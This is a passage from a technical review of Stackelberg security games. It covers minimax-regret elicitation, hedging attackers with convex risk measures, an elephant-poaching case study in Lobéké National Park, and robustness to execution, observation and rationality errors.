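A planner without records may be able to ask an expert, and minimax regret helps to decide what to ask. The regret of a coverage, for a given attacker, is the difference between what the defender would have earned had she known him perfectly and what the coverage earns. She chooses the coverage whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise over c: the largest, over all possible attackers, of (her best payoff against him − her payoff from c)

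Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014), in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, apply this to attackers whose payoffs lie in known ranges. Their example has one guard and three targets, and at every target the attacker's reward is between 0 and 10 and his penalty is between −4 and 0.

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Maximin coverage | Minimax-regret coverage |
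|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | −6 | −7 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Target 2 | 5 | −6 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Target 3 | 3 | −5 | 0 | 0.22 |

The maximin coverage puts the whole guard on target 1 because the worst loss is there, although guarding it improves the defender's payoff only from −7 to −6. If the attacker then strikes target 2, she gets −6 when she could have had 5, a regret of 11. The minimax-regret coverage reduces the largest regret to 6.2.

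There are infinitely many possible attackers, so the MIRAGE algorithm starts with a random sample of them. It finds the best coverage for the sample, which gives a lower limit on the true answer, then searches for the attacker against whom that coverage has the most regret, which gives an upper limit. It adds this attacker to the sample and repeats until the two limits meet. The search is difficult and MIRAGE only approximates it, so it can miss the worst attacker.

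Minimising the largest regret does not always lead to a less cautious defence. In the two-target example, when every risk-averse attacker is allowed, the minimax-regret coverage is again the even split. Its largest regret is 0.2, which occurs against a risk-neutral attacker. Any coverage that favours target 2 has a regret above 4.5 against a sufficiently risk-averse attacker.

Nguyen and colleagues also use regret to choose which questions to ask the experts who estimate attackers' payoffs. Each answer takes effort to get and narrows the range of values a payoff could have, often without changing the decision. Their procedures therefore concentrate on the payoffs that affect the regret.

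The same idea applies to risk attitudes. In the two-target example, only p matters, the chance of success at which the attacker is indifferent between a sure 1 and the gamble on 2 or −1. Knowing how he feels about gambles between −1 and 0 would not help the defender. Suppose she considers every p between two thirds and 1 equally likely. Knowing p exactly would raise her average payoff by 0.094 per attack. Asking an expert whether the attacker would accept the gamble at an 83 per cent chance of success would raise it by 0.046, about half as much. If the answer is yes, she can guarantee 0.093 by raising the coverage of target 2 to just under 0.546; otherwise she keeps the even split. But she should act on a yes only if the chance that the expert is mistaken is below about 2 per cent, and few judgements about a terrorist group's state of mind are that reliable.

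The defender can also learn from the attacks. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, study a leader who does not know the payoffs and finds her best commitment from the follower's responses. In the two-target example, the defender could try a coverage of (0.427, 0.573) and see where the attacker strikes. If he strikes target 2, she knows that his a is below 0.25 and gains 0.146 per attack from then on. If he strikes target 1, she has lost 5.3 on average. If she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, the experiment is worthwhile only if she expects about 37 or more attacks from people with the same attitude to risk. A park ranger who faces snares every week might accept those terms, but an airport authority would not.

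## Attackers who hedge by spreading their attacks

A poacher who sets snares every week can divide them between two valleys, and he may prefer to if he cannot tell which one the elephants will visit. None of the attackers described so far would do this on purpose. A quantal-response attacker spreads his attacks only by mistake, and an attacker who maximises his average utility never gains by spreading them. In Sinha's model of players with convex risk measures, spreading can be the attacker's only best choice, and a defence designed for an attacker who picks one target can then fail.

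### What the players average

In this model, a payoff depends on the defender's action, the attacker's action and the state of the environment, such as where a herd is grazing. Neither player controls the state or knows it in advance. There are K possible states, and state k has probability pₖ. If the defender takes action i with probability xᵢ and the attacker takes action j with probability yⱼ, a player's payoff in state k is

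gₖ = the sum over i and j of xᵢ × yⱼ × u(i, j, k)

where u(i, j, k) is the payoff from that pair of actions in that state. Each player therefore has a list of K numbers, one per state, and applies a risk measure to the list.

Qian and colleagues reverse this order, applying the utility function first and then averaging. The average utility of a mixture of targets is then a weighted average of the targets' own average utilities, with the same weights as the mixture, so no mixture can do better than the best target in it.

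Sinha's order makes sense for a gang that sends out many parties on the same night. With enough parties, luck in avoiding patrols evens out, but luck in where the herd is does not, because the herd is in the same place for all of them.

### Entropic utility

The risk measures in Sinha's model satisfy four conditions:

- Blending two uncertain payoffs state by state is worth at least the corresponding average of their values.
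- A payoff that is at least as high in every state is worth at least as much.
- Adding a sure amount to a payoff raises its value by exactly that amount.
- A sure payoff of zero is worth zero.

These measures are called convex because the conditions were first written for losses, where the inequality in the first condition is reversed. The second condition rules out the mean-variance attacker who preferred certain capture to a one-in-ten chance of success.

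Sinha's main example is entropic utility. If X is a random payoff that equals Xₖ in state k, its entropic utility is

ρ(X) = −(1/θ) × log(p₁ × e^(−θX₁) + … + p_K × e^(−θX_K))

The parameter θ is positive, and a larger θ means more risk aversion. As θ approaches zero, ρ(X) approaches the ordinary average of X. An attacker with the one-parameter utility curve and a = θ would find a sure payoff of ρ(X) as good as X. Earlier work on security games used entropic risk for the defender, facing an attacker who follows quantal response.

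The same number is also the answer to a worst-case problem:

ρ(X) = the smallest value, over all probabilities q, of q₁X₁ + … + q_K X_K + (1/θ) × (q₁ log(q₁/p₁) + … + q_K log(q_K/p_K))

An imaginary opponent may replace the probabilities p with any others, q, but doing so adds an amount to the attacker's payoff that grows as q moves away from p. The opponent's best choice makes each qₖ proportional to pₖ × e^(−θXₖ), which shifts probability towards the states where the attacker does badly. A larger θ reduces the amount added for any given q, so the shift is bigger.

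Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes the kind of person who would reason this way. This person does not fully trust their best guess about the probabilities of the states, but does trust known odds, such as those of a fair die. They prefer Ellsberg's urn with the known mixture of balls to the one with the unknown mixture. Strzalecki also shows that an observer can distinguish this distrust from an ordinary dislike of risk only by seeing how the person compares bets on the unknown states with bets at known odds.

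### A herd in one of two places

Suppose a herd is at A or B with equal probability and there are no patrols. An attack in the right place pays 1 and an attack in the wrong place pays 0. If an attacker with θ = 2 sends everything to A, his payoff is 1 in one state and 0 in the other, which is worth

−½ × log(½ × e^(−2) + ½) = 0.28

If the attacker sends half his attacks to each place, his payoff is 0.5 in both states. Because this payoff is certain, it is worth 0.5 to him. Sending three quarters to A is worth 0.44. He therefore strictly prefers the even split, although attacking either place alone gives him the same average payoff.

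In the worst-case formula, the attacker gains by splitting his attacks evenly because changing the probabilities then cannot hurt him. When he attacks only A, the imaginary opponent cuts the probability that the herd is there from 50 to 12 per cent. The penalty for that change adds 0.16 to the attacker's value, so he ends up with 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.28.

Gangwani and Sinha (2026), in *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures*, found the same effect when both players move at once. In their example, a player knows only that the first of two scenarios has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and judges each strategy by its worst case. Against an opponent who plays a fixed action, either of the player's actions is worth 0.3, but an even mixture of the two is worth 0.5.

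The benefit of spreading attacks depends on whether the attacker averages his payoffs across targets before applying his utility function. If he can strike only once and tosses a coin to choose between A and B, he still ends up with 1 or 0 at even odds. Applying entropic utility to that final result would make the coin toss worth 0.28, the same as attacking A outright. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, studied when a random decision can reduce risk. If the probabilities are known, randomising cannot reduce risk under a measure that never rates a mixture of two gambles as safer than both of them. Entropic utility is such a measure. They also found that randomising can help a decision maker who dislikes uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

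Sinha's model therefore suits a poaching gang with many snares, or an attacker who doesn't trust his own estimates of where the herd will be. It poorly describes a terrorist group that has one bomb, knows the odds fairly well, and worries mainly about the guard.

### Why checking one target at a time fails

Suppose now that the herd is at A on 70 per cent of days, and the defender has one guard, who is at A with probability c and at B otherwise. A guard foils any attack in the same place, which leaves the attacker with 0. If he sends a share y of his attacks to A, he gets y(1 − c) when the herd is at A and (1 − y)c when it is at B. The share that maximises his entropic utility is

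y = c + (1/θ) × log(7(1 − c) / 3c)

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number. Let a successful attack cost the defender 10 at A and 1 at B. A risk-neutral attacker is indifferent at c = 0.7 and attacks only B when c is higher. A curved utility function would not change this, because a single attack can pay only 1 or 0, and anyone who prefers more to less chooses the better chance of 1. The table shows what an attacker with θ = 2 does instead.

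| Coverage of A | Share of attacks on A | Defender's loss if every attack went to B | Defender's actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.21 | 1.53 |
| 0.80 | 53% | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 23% | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 0.94 | 0% | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Even a defender who knows that θ = 2 can choose the wrong coverage if she compares the targets one at a time. Attacking only B is worth more to the attacker than attacking only A once c is above about 0.79. If she set c there, she would expect him to attack only B and her average loss to be 0.24. In fact he would send about 55 per cent of his attacks to A, and she would lose about 0.9. Her best coverage is about 0.94, where he stops attacking A.

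The standard solution and BeRRA both work through the targets one by one. The defender can't do the same with a hedging attacker's options, because the attacker can choose any of infinitely many mixtures of targets.

The defender gains something from the attacker's hedging, because he responds gradually. Raising the coverage of A from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers the share of attacks on A by about two percentage points, whereas a risk-neutral attacker moves all his attacks at 0.7. At c = 0.7, where a risk-neutral attacker is indifferent, the logarithm in the formula is zero, so the hedging attacker sends 70 per cent of his attacks to A however slight his risk aversion. A defender who assumed that he was risk-neutral and would break the tie in her favour would lose about seven times what she expected.

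### When the attacker has only one best response

In the two-target example, a tiny shift of coverage can make a risk-neutral attacker strictly prefer the target that the friendly tie-breaking rule assumes. Game theorists call such a response inducible, which means that either it is the attacker's only best response, or the defender can make tiny changes to her coverage that bring his only best response as close to it as she likes.

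Inducibility can fail when the attacker may choose a mixture. Two popular risk measures show how:

- Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst half.
- Mean-semideviation is the average payoff minus a multiple of the average shortfall below it.

An attacker who used either one would also split his attacks evenly in the first herd example.

In Sinha's example for CVaR, there are two equally likely states, and both players care only about the worse one. The defender's best commitment is to play one of her two actions with probability 3/4. The attacker's first option then gives him 0.8125 in one state and 0.3125 in the other, and his second gives him 0.3125 in both. He gets 0.3125 in the worse state however he mixes them, so he is indifferent. The defender would like him to mix evenly, which is worth 0.5 to her, but she cannot bring him close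 to that mixture with a small change to her commitment. If she moves her probability slightly below 3/4, he takes only the second option, and if she moves it slightly above, he takes only the first. She gets 0 either way. Sinha gives a similar example for mean-semideviation, where the defender plans on 0.5 and gets about 0.25.

Sinha proves that two conditions together rule this out. One is that, under the attacker's risk measure, a blend of two payoffs must be worth strictly more than the average of their values, unless the payoffs differ by the same amount in every state. Two different payoffs then can't both be best for the attacker, because a blend of them would be better. Entropic utility meets this condition. CVaR and mean-semideviation do not, because doubling all the payoffs doubles their value. If X is worth v, then 2X is worth 2v, and the payoff halfway between them is worth exactly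 the average, 1.5v.

The other condition is that the game must not let two different mixtures of the tied targets give the attacker identical payoffs in every state, since every risk measure would then value them equally. The two-target example breaks this condition because it has only one state, and at (0.4, 0.6) every mixture gives the attacker 0.2 in that state.

When both conditions hold, the attacker has exactly one best response to every coverage, and it changes continuously as the coverage changes. The defender therefore has a best coverage that she can actually use, and she needs no rule about ties. Sinha also proves that the attacker never attacks more targets than there are states.

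### Why even approximate answers are hard to find

Against a risk-neutral attacker with known payoffs, the defender can find her best commitment by solving one linear program per target. Sinha proves that the problem is NP-hard when the attacker uses a risk measure, even if the defender only needs a commitment close to optimal.

The proof starts from maximum cut, a problem already known to be hard. In the version used here, every node in a network has three links, and the task is to divide the nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Berman and Karpinski showed that it is NP-hard even to distinguish networks where the best division cuts a certain share of the links from networks where it cuts at most a slightly smaller share, with a gap of about 1/156 between the two shares.

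Sinha turns such a network into a game. The defender has one action for each node and one spare action. Her probability for a node, multiplied by the number of nodes, acts as that node's label, which is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The attacker has two actions for each link, one for each node, and a large number of filler actions. Each of his actions has its own state in which it gives him a slightly higher payoff. The defender's labels also lower his payoff in some states and raise it in others. Because he hedges, he puts more weight on the actions that give him this extra payoff in the states where he is worst off. Sinha sets the payoffs so that the weight on a link's two actions is almost proportional to the difference between the labels at its ends.

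The defender earns 1 when the attacker takes a link action, 0.5 when he takes a filler action and 0 when he takes a node action. She does best by giving different labels to the ends of as many links as possible, which is the maximum-cut problem. Labels above 1 lower her score because of the node actions, and labels between 0 and 1 do not help her. If we pick a cut-off at random and put the nodes with higher labels in one group, the average number of separated links equals her score, so some cut-off separates at least that many. An algorithm that always found a nearly optimal commitment would therefore distinguish the two kinds of network.

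With its current constants, the proof shows hardness only for errors below about 0.000025 when payoffs run from 0 to 1, so a fast algorithm that always gets within 0.01 of optimal could still exist. The games in the proof also have about 80,000 filler actions for every node and no guards or coverages, so the proof doesn't establish how hard ordinary security games with hedging attackers are.

### Two ways to compute a defence

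One of Sinha's two methods is an exact mathematical program that contains the attacker's conditions for choosing well. Let q be the reweighted probabilities from the worst-case formula, let Pⱼ be the attacker's payoff at target j averaged with those probabilities, and let κ be the highest such payoff. For every target,

yⱼ ≥ 0, κ − Pⱼ ≥ 0, and yⱼ × (κ − Pⱼ) = 0

The last equation is a complementarity constraint, which requires at least one of two quantities to be zero. Here it means the attacker attacks only the targets that are best under the reweighted probabilities. In the herd example with c = 0.8, he sends 53 per cent of his attacks to A, and the reweighting raises the probability that the herd is at A from 70 to 80 per cent. An attack on A then averages 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and one on B averages 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so he has no reason to change the mixture.

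The program maximises the defender's value subject to these constraints. A 0-or-1 variable for each target can replace the complementarity constraint, as in ERASER, and the constant M, usually very large, can be 1 because all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Commercial software such as Gurobi can then work on the program directly. The program is still hard to solve because the reweighted probabilities contain exponentials and the coverages are multiplied by other unknowns.

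The other method is gradient ascent. It starts from a random coverage and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that most improves the defender's result. This requires knowing how the attacker's mixture responds to small changes in coverage, but that response has kinks where he adds or drops a target. Sinha smooths them out by adding a small bonus for variety to the attacker's payoff, equal to τ times the entropy of his mixture. With a risk-neutral attacker, this bonus produces exactly quantal response with λ = 1/τ. The smoothed attacker puts some weight on every target, and the derivative of his response can be found by solving a system of linear equations.

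After each step, the algorithm moves the coverage back to the nearest one that the guards can provide. It halves the step size when a step fails to improve the result and raises it by a fifth after five successes in a row. It shrinks τ in stages and repeats the whole climb from several random starting points. It then computes the attacker's response to each final coverage without the bonus and keeps the coverage that is best for the defender.

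Sinha proves that the defender's result falls short of the best possible by at most twice the largest gap between the smoothed and true responses, and that this gap shrinks to zero as τ does. The guarantee assumes that at least one of the climbs reaches the highest peak of the smoothed problem, but the algorithm doesn't ensure this. Finding that peak is the hardest part of the problem, and it remains unsolved, as the hardness result would suggest.

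Sinha also gives an explicit limit on the error when the attacker's utility has a minimum curvature μ:

2 × √(2 × n × τ × log(n) / μ)

where n is the number of targets. With 400 targets, τ = 0.000001 and μ = 1, the limit is about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defender can be confident that the method is sound in principle, but in a game of this size the formula says little about how close a particular answer is.

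### Up to 400 targets in an hour

Sinha compared the two methods on random security games with 40, 100, 200 or 400 targets and 50, 100 or 200 states. Each game had half as many guards as targets, a ratio at which earlier researchers had found security games especially hard to solve. Sinha tested five games of each size and gave each method about an hour per game on a laptop. The gradient method used ten starting points.

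The gradient method finished much sooner on the small and medium games, and the defender did about equally well with either method. On the largest games both ran out of time and neither was consistently better, though Gurobi's results varied more. The best possible result for those games is unknown, so the similar scores could mean that both methods came close to it or that both fell short by a similar amount. Sinha did not require the random games to meet the condition on tied targets, so the guarantee for the gradient method does not strictly cover them.

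### Elephants in Lobéké National Park

A second set of experiments used the elephant game of Krever and colleagues, set in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. GPS collars on four elephants recorded 1,592 positions between March 2003 and May 2007. Krever and colleagues laid a 7 × 7 grid over the park and grouped the positions into ten targets. Two patrols start from any of three bases and must return within seven steps. A patrol at the attacked target cuts both the poacher's gain and the park's loss by 80 per cent, to match reported rates of catching poachers.

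The payoffs are based on the money at stake. A pair of tusks sells for about 2,350 dollars on the black market, and an elephant brings in about 22,966 dollars a year from tourism. The poacher's gain is multiplied by up to 2 at targets close to the Sangha River, which offers an escape route.

Krever and colleagues used each target's average value. Sinha replaced these averages with ten possible states, one for each target, with the elephants only at that target. Each state's probability is its target's share of the recorded positions, which ranges from 3 to 18 per cent. Averaging over the states gives the original game, so the two versions are identical for risk-neutral players.

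This choice makes staying at one target risky for the poacher because it treats the elephants as always being together, although the positions came from four animals with separate collars. If the elephants were often in different parts of the park, a poacher who stayed at one target would face less risk and would probably spread his attacks less. His risk also doesn't come from being caught. A poacher who meets a patrol still averages a fifth of his usual gain, and his worst outcome is finding no elephants.

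The game had two versions. In the simple version, each patrol protects one target at no cost. In the general version, a patrol can visit several targets, and the two patrols together can cover up to seven of the ten, but longer routes cost more. The table shows how the poacher's behaviour changed with his risk aversion, averaged over different attitudes of the defender.

| Poacher's θ | Largest share of attacks on any target, simple version | General version |
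|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 26.8% | 47.2% |
| 2 | 21.8% | 38.6% |
| 5 | 17.5% | 26.8% |

An even spread over ten targets would put 10 per cent of the attacks on each. Most of the change happens between θ = 0 and θ = 1, probably because the defender's best coverage makes several targets almost equally good for the poacher on average, so even mild risk aversion is enough to make him spread his attacks.

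As the poacher spread out his attacks, the defender in the simple version concentrated her patrols on the four targets with the most elephants, which hold 61 per cent of the recorded elephant positions. She can use coverage to steer all of a risk-neutral poacher's attacks to a place where they do little harm. A poacher who attacks almost everywhere is harder to steer, so the defender does better to protect the places where elephants are most often found. Her own risk aversion mainly affected how far she moved the patrols.

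The values of θ are easier to judge in money. Sinha rescaled the payoffs so that the poacher's best possible result, worth 18,800 dollars in the game, is 1. A poacher with θ = 1 would accept as little as about 7,100 dollars for certain instead of an even chance of 18,800 or nothing. With θ = 5 he would accept about 2,600, which is very cautious for an elephant poacher.

Sinha then tested the defence on later data. The defender computed her patrols from the first 70 per cent of the positions, and the poacher chose his best response using the remaining 30 per cent. Sinha compared this defender's result with that of a defender who assumed that both players were risk-neutral. In the simple version, allowing for risk gave the largest gains when the poacher had θ = 5. Elsewhere it made little difference, and it almost never left the defender worse off.

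In the general version the gains were close to zero throughout. Sinha attributes this to the flexibility of patrols that can cover up to seven targets, which leaves less room to improve the plan. The scale of the payoffs probably also contributes. Sinha rescaled the defender's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 as well, and in the general version nearly all of that range comes from the cost of the patrols. Even an unopposed attack that finds the elephants lowers her payoff by only about 0.08. A much better defence against poaching would therefore raise her payoff only slightly, and a defender with θ = 5 would be almost risk-neutral about losing elephants.

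The test on later data shows that the defence can cope with changes in where the elephants go. It provides no evidence about poachers, because the simulated poacher had the same attitude to risk that the defence was designed for. To find out whether real poachers hedge, a ranger would need records of where they set snares on the same night, and would have to separate deliberate spreading from habit and mistakes.

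## Guarding against other errors, and the defender's own risk aversion

An attacker may treat risk exactly as the defender expects and still strike a target she did not plan for. A guard may be late, or the attacker may miscount the patrols or settle for a target that is nearly the best. In the two-target example, any of these errors can send him to target 1 when the coverage is close to the tie at (0.4, 0.6). The remedies all move coverage away from that tie, but they differ in how far they move it and what the defender needs to know first.

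### Why ties are so common

In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen call an equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best reply to the leader's mixture that leaves the leader worse off. Their main theorem is that if the follower's payoffs are fixed and each of the leader's payoffs is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment, which is either a fixed action or an unstable mixture.

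The two-target example follows this pattern. The guard covers target 1 for some fraction of the time, from 0 to 1, and target 2 for the rest. Below 0.4, the attacker chooses target 1, and the defender's average payoff rises from −10 to −5.6 as coverage of target 1 increases. Above 0.4, he chooses target 2, and her average falls from 0.2 to −1. Her best coverage is 0.4, where he is indifferent. In larger games too, her average changes linearly as long as his reply stays the same, so it is highest at a corner of the region where he gives that reply. That corner is either a fixed action or a point where another reply is equally good for him. With random payoffs, the two replies are almost never equally good for her.

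At the border, a tiny shift of coverage towards target 1 barely lowers the defender's average payoff, but a tiny shift the other way, to (0.399, 0.601), sends the attacker to target 1 and drops her average from 0.2 to −5.6. Bulinski and colleagues also prove that such a drop is seldom tiny. If the leader's payoffs are spread evenly between −W and W, the chance that her best commitment is a mixture with a drop of at most Δ is no more than a constant times Δ/W. This doesn't mean that the drop is usually large.

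Zero-sum games are an exception, because replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader. The theorem also assumes that every pair of actions has its own independent payoff. That holds with one guard and two targets, but payoffs repeat in larger security games. For example, an attack on target 1 gives the defender the same result whether a guard elsewhere is at target 2 or target 3. Ties are still nearly the norm in these larger games.

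Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, study games in which several defenders protect different targets. A tiny shift of coverage cannot settle ties in everyone's favour, because each defender wants the attacker to go somewhere else. The paper assumes instead that the attacker's choice is slightly random, and that he chooses any target more than δ worse than another with probability below some small ε. With a smooth distribution of this kind, exact ties no longer matter.

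### Attackers who cannot reach their favourite target

An attacker who can't get a visa or a ticket may have to choose his second-best target. An, Tambe and colleagues (2011) found in *Refinement of Strong Stackelberg Equilibria in Security Games* that the defender can sometimes prepare for this without lowering her expected payoff if he can attack his first choice. Their example has two guards and three targets, called P, Q and R here.

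| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target P | 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Target Q | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Target R | 6 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

The attacker gets 8 from target R even if it has a permanent guard, so he attacks R as long as P has coverage of at least one third. The defender gets 6 however she uses the rest of the second guard's time, so there are many equilibria, and standard software picks one arbitrarily. If it puts the second guard permanently on P, an attacker who cannot reach R strikes Q, and she gets 2. With coverage of 0.75 on P and 0.25 on Q, that attacker is indifferent between P and Q, and she gets 3.75 if he chooses P.

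An and colleagues' refinement picks the equilibrium that is best for the defender if the attacker goes for his second choice of target, then his third, and so on. The algorithm solves the game, fixes the coverage of the attacked target, removes that target from the attacker's options and solves again. In 100 random games with five guards, the refined schedules did much better than arbitrary ones against an attacker limited to his second to fifth choices, and also when the researchers added random errors to his payoffs. A general version of the algorithm took about eight minutes for 250 targets, and a faster one for games without restrictions on shifts took 0.2 seconds.

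The refinement can change the coverage only if the defender has spare guard time, and in the two-target example she has none. An and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if she can use all her guard time on the tied targets before any of them has a permanent guard. The coverage (0.4, 0.6) meets this condition, so the refinement leaves it unchanged. If the attacker cannot reach target 2, he strikes target 1 and the defender averages −5.6. Moving the coverage slightly off the tie, to (0.401, 0.599), improves her average only to −5.59. She should stay near the tie unless the chance that he cannot reach target 2 is above 2/13 (about 15 per cent), in which case she does better to keep the guard permanently at target 1.

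### Late guards and miscounted patrols

The police may call a dog team away from its terminal, and an attacker may mistake a passing car for a patrol. Yin, Jain and colleagues (2011), in *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty*, built a program called RECON for such errors. The defender intends a coverage c, but the actual coverage y may differ from it by up to α at each target. The attacker sees a coverage z, which may differ from y by up to β. RECON solves

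maximise over c: the smallest D(t), at the actual coverage y, over every allowed y and z and every target t that looks best to the attacker under z

The search over y and z reduces to two checks. Target t is at risk if it looks best to an attacker who underestimates its intended coverage by α + β and overestimates every other target's by the same amount. The defender's worst result there is her average payoff at coverage cₜ − α. Yin and colleagues write these conditions as a mixed-integer program like ERASER, with a 0-or-1 variable that marks each target at risk.

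In the two-target example, target 1 stays safe as long as its coverage is above 0.4 + α + β. The guard then spends less time at target 2 and may be absent from it more often than planned, so the guaranteed payoff approaches 0.2 − 4α − 2β.

| Execution error α | Observation error β | Coverage of target 1 (just above) | Guaranteed payoff (just below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
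| 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.40 |

An execution error reduces the defender's payoff twice as much as an observation error of the same size, because it misleads the attacker and weakens the protection at the target he chooses. *Addressing Execution and Observation Error in Security Games* (Jain, Yin and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar difference in a game with five targets. The defender could guarantee a payoff of −0.31 without errors, −0.49 with an observation error of 0.02 and −0.60 with an execution error of 0.02.

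Yin and colleagues tested RECON on random games with one guard for every five targets and payoffs between −10 and 10. The table gives the defender's worst-case average with 80 targets and errors of up to 0.1 in both execution and observation.

| Method | Worst-case average |
|---|---|
| RECON | −0.7 |
| Maximin coverage | −4.1 |
| Equilibrium coverage (ERASER) | −8.0 |
| COBRA | −8.4 |

The equilibrium coverage yielded 2.9 without errors, but errors of only 0.01 cut its worst case to −7.0. RECON alone took 3,948 seconds on games of this size. Starting it from a good solution found by a quick calculation cut the total time to 52 or 22 seconds, depending on the calculation.

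The worst case requires all the errors to go against the defender at once, which is unlikely in practice. Jain and colleagues therefore also simulated an attacker who estimates the coverage by watching the schedule for a fixed number of days. With 10 targets and 100 observations, RECON averaged 0.56 when set for errors of 0.01 but −0.73 when set for errors of 0.1, while COBRA averaged −0.15. A defender who prepares for much larger errors than the attacker makes can do worse than one who uses a rougher method.

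The number of days the attacker watches also matters in the two-target example. Under the even split, a risk-neutral attacker chooses target 1 if he sees the guard there on fewer than 40 per cent of days. After ten days this happens with probability 0.17, and the defender averages −0.77 if he breaks ties in her favour. After 100 days the probability is below 0.02 and she averages −0.08. At the equilibrium coverage, more watching hardly helps her, because his estimate falls below 0.4 about half the time.

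### Attackers who settle for nearly the best

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* prepares the leader for any reply within a margin δ of the follower's best, so it limits the size of the follower's error but assumes nothing about its cause. Gan, Han, Wu and Xu (2023) prove that the leader always has a best commitment if replies exactly δ below the best are excluded. If they are included, a best commitment may not exist.

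They also bound how much the leader loses by protecting herself this way. Let G be the largest number such that, for every reply, the leader has a strategy that makes that reply better for the follower than any other by at least G. If both players' payoffs run from 0 to 1 and δ is smaller than G, the leader loses at most δ/G compared with the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, so her loss shrinks to zero with δ.

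The proof mixes the equilibrium with a commitment that makes the desired reply strongly attractive to the attacker. In the two-target example, guarding target 1 permanently makes target 2 worth 3 more than target 1 to a risk-neutral attacker. Mixing this commitment into the equilibrium coverage with weight 1/30 makes target 2 worth 0.1 more, and gives the coverage of (0.42, 0.58) already found for that margin. The defender loses 0.04, while the general bound on her loss, converted to her payoffs, is 0.55.

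Gan and colleagues prove that in general games even a close approximation is NP-hard to compute, and their exact method may have to solve a linear program for every subset of the follower's replies. Security games are probably easier, because covering one target does not change another's appeal to the attacker. BeRRA's search should still work if its test treats every target within δ of the best as a possible choice, since the proof by Qian and colleagues does not require the attacker to choose exactly the best target.

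A single margin can also guard against other errors. In the two-target example, an observation error of 0.1 changes the comparison between the targets by at most 0.5, as does an error of 0.25 in each of the attacker's payoffs. A margin of 0.5 covers either error and leads to the even split. Choosing a margin for risk aversion is harder, because a very cautious attacker may give up a large average payoff to avoid capture, and the defender cannot tell how much without considering the attacker's utility curve.

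### Wrong guesses about rationality

A defender who plans for quantal response has to choose a value of λ. The table shows how much the defender loses by choosing wrongly in the two-target example. In the last column, the attacker makes no mistakes and breaks ties in the defender's favour.

| Coverage | True λ = 0.76 | True λ = 5 | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (0.40, 0.60) | −2.70 | −2.70 | 0.20 |
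| Even split (0.50, 0.50) | −1.83 | −0.34 | 0 |
| Best for λ = 5 (0.56, 0.44) | −1.43 | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| Best for λ = 0.76 (0.85, 0.15) | −0.69 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

If the attacker makes mistakes, either guess at λ does much better than assuming he makes none. The defender loses at most about 0.75 from a wrong guess, compared with 2 or more from playing the equilibrium. Rahman and colleagues, who describe this protection as insurance, tested it in August 2026 on two networks protected by decoys, one with 8 machines and one with 16. They scored each network on both the older and the newer version of the severity scale, which gave four games. In each game they computed the best commitment for six assumed values of λ and tried each against six true values. The quantal commitment beat the equilibrium in all 144 comparisons.

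The size of the gain is harder to judge. In the 16-machine game with the newer scale, the defender's payoff was about −77.4 under the equilibrium and between 0.03 and 0.49 higher under the quantal commitments, a gain of less than 1 per cent. Rahman and colleagues also varied the payoffs and costs over 25 settings of the 16-machine game and report gains of 46 to 175 per cent, with the quantal commitment ahead in every setting.

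The difference probably comes from the scale rather than the settings themselves, which include the standard payoffs of the main game. Rahman and colleagues rescaled the payoffs separately for each setting and expressed the gain as a percentage of what the equilibrium earned, and that percentage depends on where the scale has its zero. In the two-target example with λ = 0.76, the defender moves from −2.70 to −0.69, a gain of 74 per cent. If all her payoffs were 100 lower, neither player would choose differently, but the same gain would be 2 per cent. The paper does not give the payoffs behind the 25 percentages, so readers cannot convert them into points. The 25 settings are therefore good evidence that the gain is positive, but they don't reliably show how large it is.

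The gain in points can be small or substantial, depending mainly on how much the defender's payoff varies among the tied targets. With the newer severity scale, the tied targets differ by only 1.3 points. With the older one, they differ by almost 29, and the equilibrium gives the defender about −80, while the quantal commitment for λ = 2 gives about −65.5 against an attacker with that λ.

Rahman and colleagues also tested the commitment for λ = 2 on 18 simulated attackers, some of whom did not follow quantal response. It did better than the equilibrium against 12, roughly tied against two and lost narrowly against four, by 0.12 to 0.24 points. The losses came against attackers who usually or always attacked a single best target. One of them always chose the target assumed by the equilibrium's tie-breaking rule, which favours the defender, so the equilibrium earned exactly its predicted payoff.

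This protection does not reliably extend to risk-averse attackers. In the two-target example, the best coverage for λ = 5 happens to keep every risk-averse attacker at target 2, because target 1 has the higher coverage. A defender who assumes λ = 50 covers target 1 only 43 per cent of the time. An attacker whose utility curve is on average about 1.5 times as steep between −1 and 1 as between 1 and 2 then attacks target 1, leaving the defender with an expected payoff of −5.3.

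### Several errors at once

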